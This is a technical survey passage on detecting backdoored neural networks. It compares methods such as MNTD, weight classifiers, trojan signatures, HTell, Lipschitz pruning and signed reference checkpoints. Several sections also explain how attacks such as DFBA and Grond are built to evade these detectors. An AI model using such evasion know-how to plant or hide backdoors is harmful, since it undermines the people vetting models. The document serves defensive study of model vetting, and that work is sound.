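Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the method of Xu and colleagues, feeds ten specially made inputs, called queries, to the suspect model and classifies the model by its outputs. The preparation has four steps:

1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on a small clean dataset, each from different random starting weights.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored shadow models. For each one, choose a random trigger and target class, add the trigger to 5–50% of the training examples, relabel them and train on the result.
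3. Feed the same ten queries to every shadow model and record the outputs.
4. Train the meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, to predict from these outputs which shadow models have a backdoor. Adjust the queries at the same time.

The random triggers in step 2 come from one formula:

x' = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)Δ + αx)

As before, m is the mask and Δ is the pattern, while α is the trigger's transparency. At α = 0 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at α = 0.9 it contributes only a tenth of the pixel's value. The formula covers both small solid patches and faint patterns over the whole image.

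If f is a model and q₁ to q₁₀ are the queries, MNTD represents the model by joining its outputs into one list:

R(f) = [f(q₁), f(q₂), …, f(q₁₀)]

For a ten-class model, this list has 100 numbers. Clean and backdoored models give similar outputs for most inputs, so random queries are not very informative. MNTD therefore looks for the queries and the meta-classifier weights θ that together minimise

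Σᵢ loss(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

where bᵢ is 1 if shadow model i has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The queries start as random noise. Gradients pass from the meta-classifier's error back through the shadow models to the queries' pixels, which gradually change into inputs that separate the two groups.

The shadow models can be much less accurate than the model being tested. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they used 2% of the training data and reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the models under test. MNTD still achieved an average AUC above 0.97 across images, speech, electricity-use records and film reviews.

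Preparation for MNIST took about 14 hours, and checking each suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. This suits a repository that checks many similar models, but someone vetting a single model has to do all the preparation for one check. If each shadow model took an hour to train, 4,096 of them would take 171 days on one machine. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models could give good results, which would reduce the time to 11 days.

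### Backdoors that the shadow models did not include

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several kinds of backdoor absent from its training examples. The table gives AUCs for three of them.

| Unseen attack | MNTD, MNIST | MNTD, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, MNIST | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all backdoor | 0.9995 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| Parameter attack | 0.9999 | 0.989 | 0.5 or less | 0.531 |
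| Latent attack | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.838 |

A latent attack hides a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. MNTD also detected backdoors with new trigger shapes, and it scored 0.81–0.90 on a cat-and-dog task when none of the shadow models shared the suspect model's architecture.

The parameter attack, TrojNN, counts as poisoned training because it retrains the model, although it seems the most relevant to implanted trojans. The attacker needs no real training data because the poisoned examples start from inputs reconstructed from the model itself. Xu and colleagues mention another attack that manipulates parameters directly, but they did not test MNTD on it.

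A version of MNTD trained only on clean models flags any model that looks different from them. On the parameter attack, this version scored 0.5 or less on both datasets. The full version therefore probably succeeded because the attacked models resembled the poisoned models it was trained on, not because they looked unusual next to clean models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the clean-only version was also erratic on other attacks.

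Retraining might also leave its own traces. Xu and colleagues do not describe a control group of clean models retrained on reconstructed inputs, so part of MNTD's score could reflect the retraining instead of the backdoor.

### Why MNTD misses DFBA

Cao and colleagues trained five fully connected and five convolutional MNIST classifiers, inserted a DFBA backdoor into each, and ran the published MNTD code on them. It detected none of the ten backdoors.

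This is compatible with MNTD's near-perfect score on the parameter attack, because that attack and DFBA affect a model's ordinary outputs differently. The parameter attack's retraining can change weights throughout the network, which shifts the outputs for inputs without a trigger. MNTD tunes its queries to detect such shifts. A model backdoored with DFBA gives exactly the same outputs as a clean model unless an input activates the switch.

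As before, let f be the model with DFBA and h the same model with the path's neurons deleted. If every query leaves the switch off, the equivalence theorem gives f(q) = h(q) for all ten queries. It follows that

R(f) = R(h), and so META(R(f)) = META(R(h))

The meta-classifier gives the backdoored model the same score as a clean model that lacks one neuron per layer. MNTD's detection rate for DFBA therefore equals its false-alarm rate on those pruned clean models. Improving the meta-classifier's accuracy on clean models would make it catch fewer DFBA backdoors.

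The argument holds only if MNTD's queries leave the switch off. MNTD tunes them on shadow models, none of which contains the suspect model's switch, so tuning doesn't guide them toward its trigger. But DFBA's guarantee also assumes that pixels stay within their allowed range, and Xu and colleagues don't specify such a limit when they describe query tuning.

The four-pixel switch from the earlier example shows why this could matter. Its weights are 0.6, −0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and its bias is −1.4. Suppose a query has the values 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in those positions, where 1 is normally the maximum. The weighted sum is 1.65, so the switch outputs 0.25, more than the 0.1 it gives for the real trigger. A vetter who can feed out-of-range values to the model might therefore activate the path without knowing the trigger. This follows from DFBA's formula, not from an experiment, and Cao and colleagues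 do not report whether any of MNTD's queries activated the path.

MNTD again detected none of five models when tested on the DFBA variant that clean images weakly activate. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover that variant, whose outputs can differ from a clean model's. MNTD probably missed these models because the differences were unlike those the meta-classifier had learned from poisoned examples.

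### What zero out of five can support

If MNTD's true detection rate is d and the five results are independent, the probability that it misses all five backdoors is

(1 − d)⁵

A classifier with a 45% detection rate would still miss five backdoored models in a row about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, zero detections out of five therefore rules out only rates above 45%. Pooling the two architectures gives zero out of ten and lowers the limit to 26%, but this assumes that the detection rate is the same for both. To show that the rate is below 5%, Cao and colleagues would have needed 59 misses in a row.

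Those limits also apply to the particular meta-classifier they trained. If its training had gone badly, its judgments of all the models would have been affected, and testing more models would not have revealed the problem.

Cao and colleagues report the share of backdoored models that MNTD identified but not its false-positive rate on clean models, which is a bigger gap. A meta-classifier that labelled every model clean would also have detected none of the five backdoored models. They also do not report running the same meta-classifier on ordinary poisoned models, which would have shown whether it worked in their set-up.

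A detection rate is also not directly comparable with the AUCs of Xu and colleagues. AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, while a detection rate also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off were too high, MNTD could rank every DFBA model above every clean one and still detect none. The equivalence theorem is better evidence than the count because it gives a reason to expect the ranking itself to fail whenever the queries leave the switch off.

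### Evading MNTD through training

An attacker who trains a backdoor can also evade MNTD. With access to the meta-classifier and its queries, the attacker can add its score to the training loss:

training loss + c · META(R(f))

Training then favours weights that contain the backdoor and look clean. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this training always defeated the standard version of MNTD and barely reduced accuracy or attack success.

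One countermeasure gives the meta-classifier random weights, keeps them secret and tunes only the queries. The attacker can practise against a different random meta-classifier but doesn't know which one the vetter will use. Under this attack, the meta-classifier's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Secrecy would not help against DFBA, because the backdoored model's outputs match a clean model's for any queries that leave the backdoor's switch off.

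Some trained backdoors evade MNTD even when the attacker has no access to the meta-classifier. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), MNTD detected backdoored malware classifiers with an AUC of 0.960 when the trigger disguised any malicious program, but it failed when the backdoor was meant to protect only the attacker's own malware. MNTD seems to have had less to recognise when the trigger worked on fewer inputs.

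### Linear weight classification

A vetter with the model file can classify the weights themselves, without running the model at all. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) do this with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. If T is the list of all the weights in a model, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

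p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

Here w contains one coefficient for each weight in the model, and b is a constant. Training fits w and b to a set of models labelled clean or backdoored. A positive coefficient means that a larger weight at that position pushes the classifier towards labelling the model backdoored.

A network may have tens of millions of weights but only a few hundred example models, so the classifier could easily latch onto coincidences. Huster and colleagues therefore prepare the weights first:

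1. Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's connections) by its standard deviation. This puts models with generally larger or smaller weights on the same scale.
2. If the models started from random weights, sort the values within each tensor from smallest to largest.
3. Test how well each tensor separates clean and backdoored models on its own, and keep the best 25.
4. Within those tensors, test each weight on its own and keep the 1,000 most informative ones.
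5. Train the logistic regression on those 1,000 values.

The score for a single weight k in step 4 is

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one of 0.9, because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient.

Sorting the weights in each layer removes the effect of neuron order, which is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the thousandth weight in one may not correspond to the thousandth in the other. If one layer contains 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7 and another contains 0.7, 0.2 and −0.5, both become −0.5, 0.2, 0.7 after sorting. The classifier then compares weights by rank, but it loses the information about which neuron each weight belongs to.

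Models fine-tuned from the same starting network usually keep their neurons in the same order, so sorting them can discard useful information. For these models, it helps to subtract the starting network's weights instead.

Huster and colleagues have no firm explanation for why backdoored weights are recognisable. They expected poisoned models to have larger weights, because a small trigger must produce a strong reaction. But in one set of image classifiers, the average weight sizes of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that they predicted backdoors no better than chance. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each tensor separately reached 64% accuracy, so the weights did contain some information about poisoning.

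### Scores in TrojAI

TrojAI tested detectors in a series of rounds. In most rounds, the organisers released labelled clean and backdoored models for training and kept others for testing. The table compares linear weight classification with the best competing entry listed by Huster and colleagues. It also includes a method that Reese and colleagues describe in the programme's final report of January 2026, which trains a classifier on statistics for each layer, such as its average weight.

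| TrojAI round | Linear weight classification | Weight statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These AUCs are impressive for methods that never run the suspect model, except in round 13, where the training and test models had different distributions and triggers. In that round, linear weight classification did little better than guessing, and the only method to score above 0.8 used trigger inversion.

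A change of trigger doesn't always cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 Fashion-MNIST models, some with a checkerboard trigger and others with a watermark. The version of the classifier with sorting, trained on one trigger, scored 0.83–1.00 on the other. But both backdoors were inserted through training, so the test doesn't show that the classifier can detect backdoors inserted another way.

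Reese and colleagues found that detectors were often specialised to the round they were built for. They took detectors of various kinds from three image-classification rounds and ran them on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round but poorly in both of the others. Another team's became more general as the programme went on, but many detectors still failed on models from a slightly different version of poisoned training.

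Huster and colleagues say their method needs enough "representative training models", generally about 50. An earlier round of language tasks supplied only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. With additional training models, the average AUC was 0.77. Larger networks are also harder to check, probably because a backdoor can spread across many spare weights instead of noticeably changing a few.

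A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful for vetting a single model. In round 16, linear weight classification ranked models fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89. But its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.69, the same score a detector would get by always answering "50%". Its stated probabilities were therefore a poor guide to any individual model.

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share in a public repository is presumably far lower. If 10 out of 10,000 models had backdoors, a detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag nine or ten backdoored models and about 500 clean ones.

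### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, used backdoors that the organisers had designed to be hard to detect. Its models started from random weights, which made sorting essential. Huster and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Data and network | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
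| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

On TrojAI's round 11, where models had started from shared pretrained networks, sorting instead lowered the ResNet score from 1.00 to 0.80. Someone vetting a model therefore needs to know how its training began, or at least to try the classifier both with and without sorting.

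The organisers did not release labels for the competition's test models, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly set aside 10% of the labelled training models for testing. Their test and training models therefore came from the same source, which is the most favourable case for this kind of classifier.

MNTD was one of the baselines in the *Trojan Detection Challenge*. According to a post on the competition's forum, Neural Cleanse performed about as well, so MNTD no longer had the wide lead it held in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Song, Poovendran and colleagues report in their overview of the competition that participants greatly improved on the baselines.

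### How the test models got their backdoors

None of the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues describe used backdoors edited directly into the weights. For images, the organisers added triggers to the training data and changed the labels. They trained the language models on altered text and the malware detectors on altered files. For the game-playing agents, they changed the rewards during training so that an agent learned, for example, to walk into lava when it saw the trigger.

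TrojAI's final report has a section on weight manipulation, but it reviews published attacks on language models and doesn't connect them to any round. TrojAI's scores are therefore strong evidence about trained backdoors but provide no direct evidence about implanted trojans.

The same is true of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Its organisers based their attacks on BadNets and Blended, and modified both to make them harder to detect. According to the detection contest's CodaLab page, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the final-round networks were "trained with" the winning entry from a separate contest to create evasive backdoors.

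*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) applies logistic regression to small add-ons for language models, but its training and test examples still come from poisoned training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one scanner for language models on directly edited weights. The scanner labelled four of five edited models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious.

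Linear weight classification has no published score on the handcrafted backdoor or DFBA, and its formula gives little reason for confidence that it would detect either. The classifier uses 1,000 weights, so in a network with ten million it leaves out 99.99% of them. An edit to the omitted weights can affect the score only indirectly, by changing a tensor's standard deviation or the order of its sorted values. Even if an edit changes the 1,000 chosen weights, their coefficients reflect what poisoned training does to them, so the edit could make the model look more or less suspicious.

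### Training on implanted examples

One remedy is to include implanted trojans among the training examples. Xu and colleagues suggest extending their set of shadow models when new attacks appear. This would be quick for DFBA, which takes less than a second to insert. A vetter who already had 2,048 clean shadow models could make a backdoored copy of each in about half an hour.

Adding models with implanted trojans to the training set would do little for MNTD. As long as the queries leave the trojans' switches off, these models produce the same outputs as clean models with a few neurons missing, so the meta-classifier could at best learn to recognise the missing neurons. Tuning the queries would also help little, because each copy can have a different trigger and a switch that stays off provides no gradient towards its trigger.

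A classifier that reads the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Standard DFBA sets many of a neuron's incoming weights to exactly zero, and after sorting, those zeros form a flat stretch that a classifier could learn to recognise. But the attacker can replace the zeros with small random values, and a classifier trained to look for zeros might then miss the backdoor. The vetter would also need training examples of the disguised version and of any other implant an attacker might use.

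## Looking for unusual weights in a single model

Classifiers trained on weights need dozens of labelled example models, but a vetter who has only the suspect file can check whether some of its weights look out of place. These checks rely on the assumption that a backdoor needs unusually large weights or an unusual arrangement of them. They don't have to activate the backdoor, so DFBA's path gains no protection from staying silent. Standard DFBA makes conspicuous changes to the weights, whereas Hong and colleagues designed the handcrafted backdoor to avoid them.

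### Histograms, noise and clipping

The simplest check is a histogram of each layer's weights. In a trained network, these usually form a bell curve around zero, and a few very large weights would show up far from the rest. Hong and colleagues therefore kept every edited weight within the range already present in its layer. They plotted the weights of a clean, a poisoned and a handcrafted version of their fully connected house-number network, in which the edits affected the largest share of weights. All three closely followed a bell curve. The plots cover only one type of network and don't provide a detection rate, but they suggest that histograms are little help against either kind of backdoor.

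A histogram also doesn't show where each weight is in the layer. Shuffling a layer's weights would destroy the model but leave the histogram unchanged, so an attacker can rearrange many weights without affecting the histogram.

Clipping uses the same idea to try to remove a backdoor, by capping every weight at a chosen maximum. Hong and colleagues tried maximums from 100% down to 10% of the model's largest weight. The handcrafted backdoor survived both clipping and random noise, but they report no results from poisoned models for comparison, so these tests don't show that handcrafted backdoors are harder to remove than trained ones.

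### What DFBA's default settings leave behind

By default, DFBA amplifies its signal from 0.1 to 100 with one large weight per layer. If L is the number of layers and γ is the amplifying weight, the rule that Cao and colleagues use is

λγ^(L−1) = 100, with λ = 0.1

so γ = 1,000^(1/(L−1)). What follows is arithmetic from these settings, not a published detection result.

In the two-layer MNIST network, γ is 1,000, and ten of the output layer's 320 weights are +1,000 or −1,000, one for each class. Ordinary output weights are rarely larger than a few units, so a histogram would reveal the backdoor at once.

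With 18 layers, γ is only about 1.5. Whether that stands out depends on what the vetter measures. A filter in the last stage of ResNet-18 has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 incoming weights. Suppose ordinary weights there have a standard deviation of 0.02, which is about what a common initialisation method gives. An ordinary filter's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is then about 1.4. The backdoor's filter has a norm of 1.5, so a test based on norms would probably miss it. But its one large weight is 75 standard deviations from zero. That weight would be too small to see on a plot of the layer's 2.4 million weights, but it would be at the top of a list of the largest ones.

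The other 4,607 weights in that filter are exactly zero. In the first layer of the two-layer network, the switch has 784 incoming weights, and 768 of them are zero when the trigger is 4 × 4 pixels. Ordinary training almost never produces exact zeros, so a vetter could count them for each neuron and look for one whose weights are nearly all zero. The count would be less informative for a model that someone had deliberately made sparse to save memory.

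Cao and colleagues considered a simpler version of this test, which counts the zeros in the whole model. They answered it by replacing the zeros with small random values, the same change that evaded the pruning of silent neurons. This defeats a count of exact zeros, but the values' standard deviation of 0.001 is still far below the 0.02 of ordinary weights in the example. A vetter could also test how much of a filter's squared norm comes from its largest weight, which would be 99.8% in this filter and roughly 0.3% in an ordinary one.

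Clipping should also work much better on standard DFBA than on the handcrafted backdoor. If the vetter clipped every weight to 1 or less, a signal passing through one neuron per layer could not grow beyond 0.1. This calculation leaves out normalisation layers, which can also amplify signals. If the network's ordinary weights are all smaller than 1, clipping would not change them.

### Trojan signatures in the final layer

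Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) propose a more specific test in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. They look only at the final layer, where each class has one row of weights, and argue that poisoned training makes the target class's row unusually positive.

Let z be the activations that reach the final layer for one training example. Training changes the row for class i as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

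Here η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the example has label i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled i. Since ReLU activations are never negative, examples labelled i increase the weights in row i, and all other examples decrease them. Poisoned examples come from every class but carry the target label, so they also increase the target row's weights on features of the other classes.

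To measure the effect, Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose a model has eight classes. One class has a row average of 0.012, and the others range from −0.002 to 0.003. Then Q = 0.009/0.014 = 0.64. For eight values, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the class with the 0.012 average is a suspected target.

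The test worked well on 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models. For triggers in the form of small coloured shapes, a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. With 9% of clean models flagged, the test missed 16.3% of backdoored ones according to the paper's table, but 2% according to its text. Q also tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, as the explanation predicts.

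Reese and colleagues, who describe the test as one of TrojAI's methods, limit the explanation to universal triggers, which work on images of any class. The test should miss an all-to-all backdoor, because such a backdoor gives every row some poisoned examples and leaves no single outlier.

An implanted trojan never goes through these updates, so the explanation doesn't apply to it. It can still disturb the row averages, because the attacker has to connect the backdoor to the target class somehow. In default DFBA, the path's last neuron has a weight of +γ to the target and −γ to every other class. If d neurons feed the final layer, this separates the target's average from the others by 2γ/d:

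| Network | Layers | γ | Neurons feeding the final layer | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2 | 1,000 | 32 | 62.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 18 | 1.5 | 512 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 101 | 1.07 | 2,048 | 0.001 |

In the first network, Q would be very close to 1, and the test would identify the right class. In the deep networks, ordinary differences between rows could easily hide the separation. These figures are also calculated from DFBA's settings. The handcrafted backdoor also strengthens connections to the target class, but it keeps them within the layer's existing range, so any signature is probably weak.

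### Data-free checks published in 2026

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that tests of a single statistic are unstable because a backdoor's effect on the weights varies with the attack and the network. It can enlarge the target class's row, change a few weights in that row or raise the class's bias. Their method, HTell, therefore measures the combined effect of these changes by feeding random numbers straight into the final layers and checking whether one class gets an unusually strong response.

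For networks with ReLU activations, the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1. If there is only one final layer, the average score for class i is then

½ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is the class's bias. This is half the row sum plus the bias, so HTell's average response is close to the trojan signature with the bias included.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 21 types of attack. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored models, wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones and took about 13 milliseconds per model. The attacks include a data-free edit that appears to be DFBA, since the insertion time they quote for it, 73.3 milliseconds, matches DFBA's. But the overall detection rate doesn't show how well HTell detected any one attack, because the 1% it missed is about 60 models, which could all have the same kind of backdoor.

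HTell has one advantage against DFBA. Its random numbers enter the network after the switch, so they activate the path's last neuron, which no clean image does. On average, this adds γ/2 to the target's score and subtracts γ/2 from the others. This amount is 500 in the two-layer network but only 0.75 in an 18-layer one. The equivalence theorem does not protect DFBA here, because it covers only images that pass through the whole model.

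Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, propose a check for transformers. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to a running representation of the image, from which the final layer reads off the class scores. A backdoor might create a shortcut from an early layer directly to one class. The method multiplies each class's final row cᵢ by the output weights W of the first few layers and counts the strong connections:

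sᵢ = number of entries in |cᵢᵀW| larger than t

It then compares the two highest counts:

Z = (highest − second highest) / max(standard deviation of all counts except the highest, t)

A model is suspicious if Z is above 3. If the top class had 30 strong connections, the next had 6 and the standard deviation was 2, Z would be 12.

The check easily found two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, WaNet and BPP, which warp the image slightly or reduce its range of colours. It failed on attacks with patch triggers, such as TrojNN. Results also depended on t and the number of layers, which a vetter would have to choose without knowing the attack. All the test models came from poisoned training. The tests did not include the data-free transformer implant of Shen and colleagues, but it uses patch triggers, on which the check did worst.

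### Lipschitz pruning

Lipschitz pruning, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2022, looks for neurons that could amplify a signal too strongly. A neuron's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change for each unit of change in its input. For a fully connected neuron this is the norm of its incoming weights, and for a convolutional filter a similar calculation gives an upper bound. Within each layer, the method takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these constants and deletes every neuron whose constant is larger than

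μ + uσ

The vetter chooses u. A smaller value deletes more neurons and does more damage to accuracy.

In a small layer, a high u makes the rule useless. A neuron with an unusually large constant also raises the standard deviation, so in a layer of n neurons its constant can never be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, even if it is a million times larger than the rest. For 32 neurons the limit is about 5.6.

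Cao and colleagues adapted DFBA to evade Lipschitz pruning by making the amplifying weights in the middle layers small enough to avoid removal and moving the amplification into the output layer, which the method does not prune. On MNIST, the backdoor kept a high success rate for every u they tried, from 0 to 10, but for u above 5.6 the rule could not have removed any neurons from the 32-neuron hidden layer of their fully connected network. They also report 100% success after Lipschitz pruning on CIFAR-10.

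Moving the amplification out of the middle layers makes the backdoor easier to find in the output layer. If the middle layers pass the signal on unchanged, the output layer needs a weight of 1,000 to raise it from 0.1 to 100, regardless of the network's depth. In ResNet-18, this would raise the target's row average by almost 2, which the Q-test would almost certainly detect. Even a final signal of 10 would raise the average by 0.2.

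The DFBA variant that survived fine-pruning on MNIST has the same problem in its first layer. Cao and colleagues drew the switch's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4,000, so the middle layers don't amplify at all. A histogram of the first layer would expose these weights immediately. Surprisingly, Cao and colleagues report that this variant also survived Lipschitz pruning. Their default network has 16 filters in its first layer, so a filter that extreme would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule should delete it for any lower u. They do not give the u they used for that test.

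### An independent test of DFBA

A 2025 study, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses. Nine of the defenses try to remove the backdoor by pruning or fine-tuning, and the others try to detect backdoored models, triggered inputs or poisoned training data. DFBA was the only attack that directly edits a trained model's weights. On CIFAR-10, each attack fell below 60% success, the study's threshold for a failed attack, against at least one pruning or fine-tuning method.

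The table shows success rates for six attacks, including the study's own, Grond. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that tends to shrink unusually large weight norms. Narcissus poisons images without changing their labels, and Adap-Blend is designed to make triggered images produce ordinary activations.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No defense | Lipschitz pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
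| Blended | 100% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 97.8% | 24.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 99.6% | 22.4% |
| DFBA | 100% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

In the 2025 study, Lipschitz pruning almost eliminated DFBA and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.03 points. This differs from the 100% that Cao and colleagues report, probably because they had adapted their attack to this defense, whereas the 2025 study generally used each attack's default settings. If so, the defense works on standard DFBA but not on a version built to evade it.

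The study also found that plain fine-tuning cut DFBA's success to 10.1%, although Cao and colleagues prove that the loss gradient can't change a silent path. Weight decay or normalisation layers might explain the difference, since the proof covers neither. The two papers' versions of DFBA may also differ. The backdoored model in the 2025 study had a clean accuracy of 88.99%, while Cao and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 91.33%. I-BAU left the backdoor intact and accuracy at 85.48% in one paper, but ruined the CIFAR-10 model in the other.

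### Grond: training a backdoor to pass the test

Grond uses Lipschitz pruning, a defense, while training the backdoored model. The attacker poisons the training data with a faint pattern, optimised in advance to push images towards the target class. After each pass through the data, the attacker calculates every filter's Lipschitz bound and finds the filters that exceed the limit set by Lipschitz pruning with u = 3. The attacker replaces those filters' weights with the layer's average weight, then continues training. Over many rounds, the backdoor spreads across the network instead of being concentrated in a few prominent neurons.

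This step accounts for much of the attack's resistance. On InceptionNeXt, a modern convolutional network, FT-SAM cut the attack's success rate to 2.4% without the step, but only to 92.0% with it. Adding the step to BadNets, Blended and several other attacks also made them harder to remove by pruning.

On another network, DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced Grond's success rate to 17–24%. Grond also requires control of the whole training run, which someone who only edits a downloaded model doesn't have. But it shows that a backdoor can pass these checks without direct editing of the weights. Lipschitz pruning removed the implanted DFBA but missed a trained backdoor, because only the trained one was designed to evade that check.

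### When the attacker knows the test

Hong and colleagues expect this pattern to continue. They doubt that any tool can find every backdoor, because an attacker can adjust the weights to get around a defense once it is public. They compare the task to finding unknown malicious code in a compiled program. Researchers have since proved that finding some implants is computationally intractable. A test for zeros or for one large weight per layer is easy to evade, because an attacker who knows the test knows exactly what to change.

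But the changes have drawbacks. DFBA still has to amplify its signal somewhere, and moving the amplification away from one check can expose it to another. Cao and colleagues suggest distributing the backdoor over several paths. Ten separate paths through an 18-layer network would lower the amplifying weight only from 1.5 to about 1.3. Connecting ten neurons in each layer to all ten in the next would lower it to 0.15, because each neuron would add up ten signals. That is much closer to an ordinary weight, but the attacker would have to overwrite ten working neurons per layer, and some layers of ResNet-18 have only 64 filters. DFBA already lowered accuracy on ImageNet by up to 2.7 points when it overwrote a single neuron per layer.

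The attacker also has to choose how to disguise the trojan before releasing the file. Someone vetting the file later can use tests developed since its release, or tests that nobody has published.

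## Comparing a model with a trusted reference checkpoint

A vetter who has a trusted copy of the original weights can look for changes without knowing what a backdoored network looks like. Hong and colleagues kept every edited weight within its layer's usual range, but this comparison would still reveal the edits because each edited weight differs from the original. Legitimate changes show up too, however, and a fine-tuned or compressed copy can differ from the original in every weight.

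The comparison has six steps:

1. Download the reference from its original publisher, not from whoever supplied the suspect model.
2. Check the reference's signature or hash.
3. Put both models in the same numerical format and match their layers by name and shape.
4. Subtract the reference from the suspect, tensor by tensor.
5. Find where the differences are and how large they are.
6. Work out what could explain them.

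For each tensor W, step 4 gives the weight diff

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

Step 3 can go wrong when the two checkpoints are stored in different formats. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had to correct for GPT-2-medium's format, which stores matrices transposed and joins three attention matrices into one. Without that correction, two equivalent models would seem to differ everywhere. Rounding causes smaller differences. Converting a model to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change each weight by up to 0.4%, so the vetter should convert the reference the same way before subtracting.

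### Hashes and signatures

If the supplier claims that the suspect model is an exact copy of the reference, a matching hash is enough to confirm it. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A match therefore rules out tampering after the publisher computed the hash. A mismatch is less informative, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. After a mismatch, the vetter can subtract the reference's tensors from the suspect's, and every difference should be exactly zero if the weights are the same.

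An attacker who uploads a tampered model can upload its hash too, so the hash has to come from the original publisher. A digital signature makes its origin easier to check. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends signing all of a model's files together. As CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains, the publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and accepts the model only if every hash matches the manifest. CoSAI advises running these checks right after download and again just before loading the model.

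*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for signing and verifying models of any format or size. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, then turned the software's signature format into a standard, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The standard works with a company's own certificates, plain keys or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

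NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle as another model hub that has adopted the signing format.

A signature identifies who released a file and shows that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. CoSAI notes that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, and that an insider could tamper with a model between training and signing.

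Each fine-tuned or compressed copy also needs a new signature from whoever made it, and a signature from an unknown intermediary doesn't show what they did to the weights. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing software components, can record which model another came from but provide no cryptographic proof of it. Sharif proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to the model's outputs, but this is not yet a standard.

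### A worked example

The MNIST network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 25,408 weights and 42 biases, or 25,450 values. Suppose a supplier offers what it claims is an exact copy, but the hash doesn't match, so the vetter subtracts the reference's values from the copy's.

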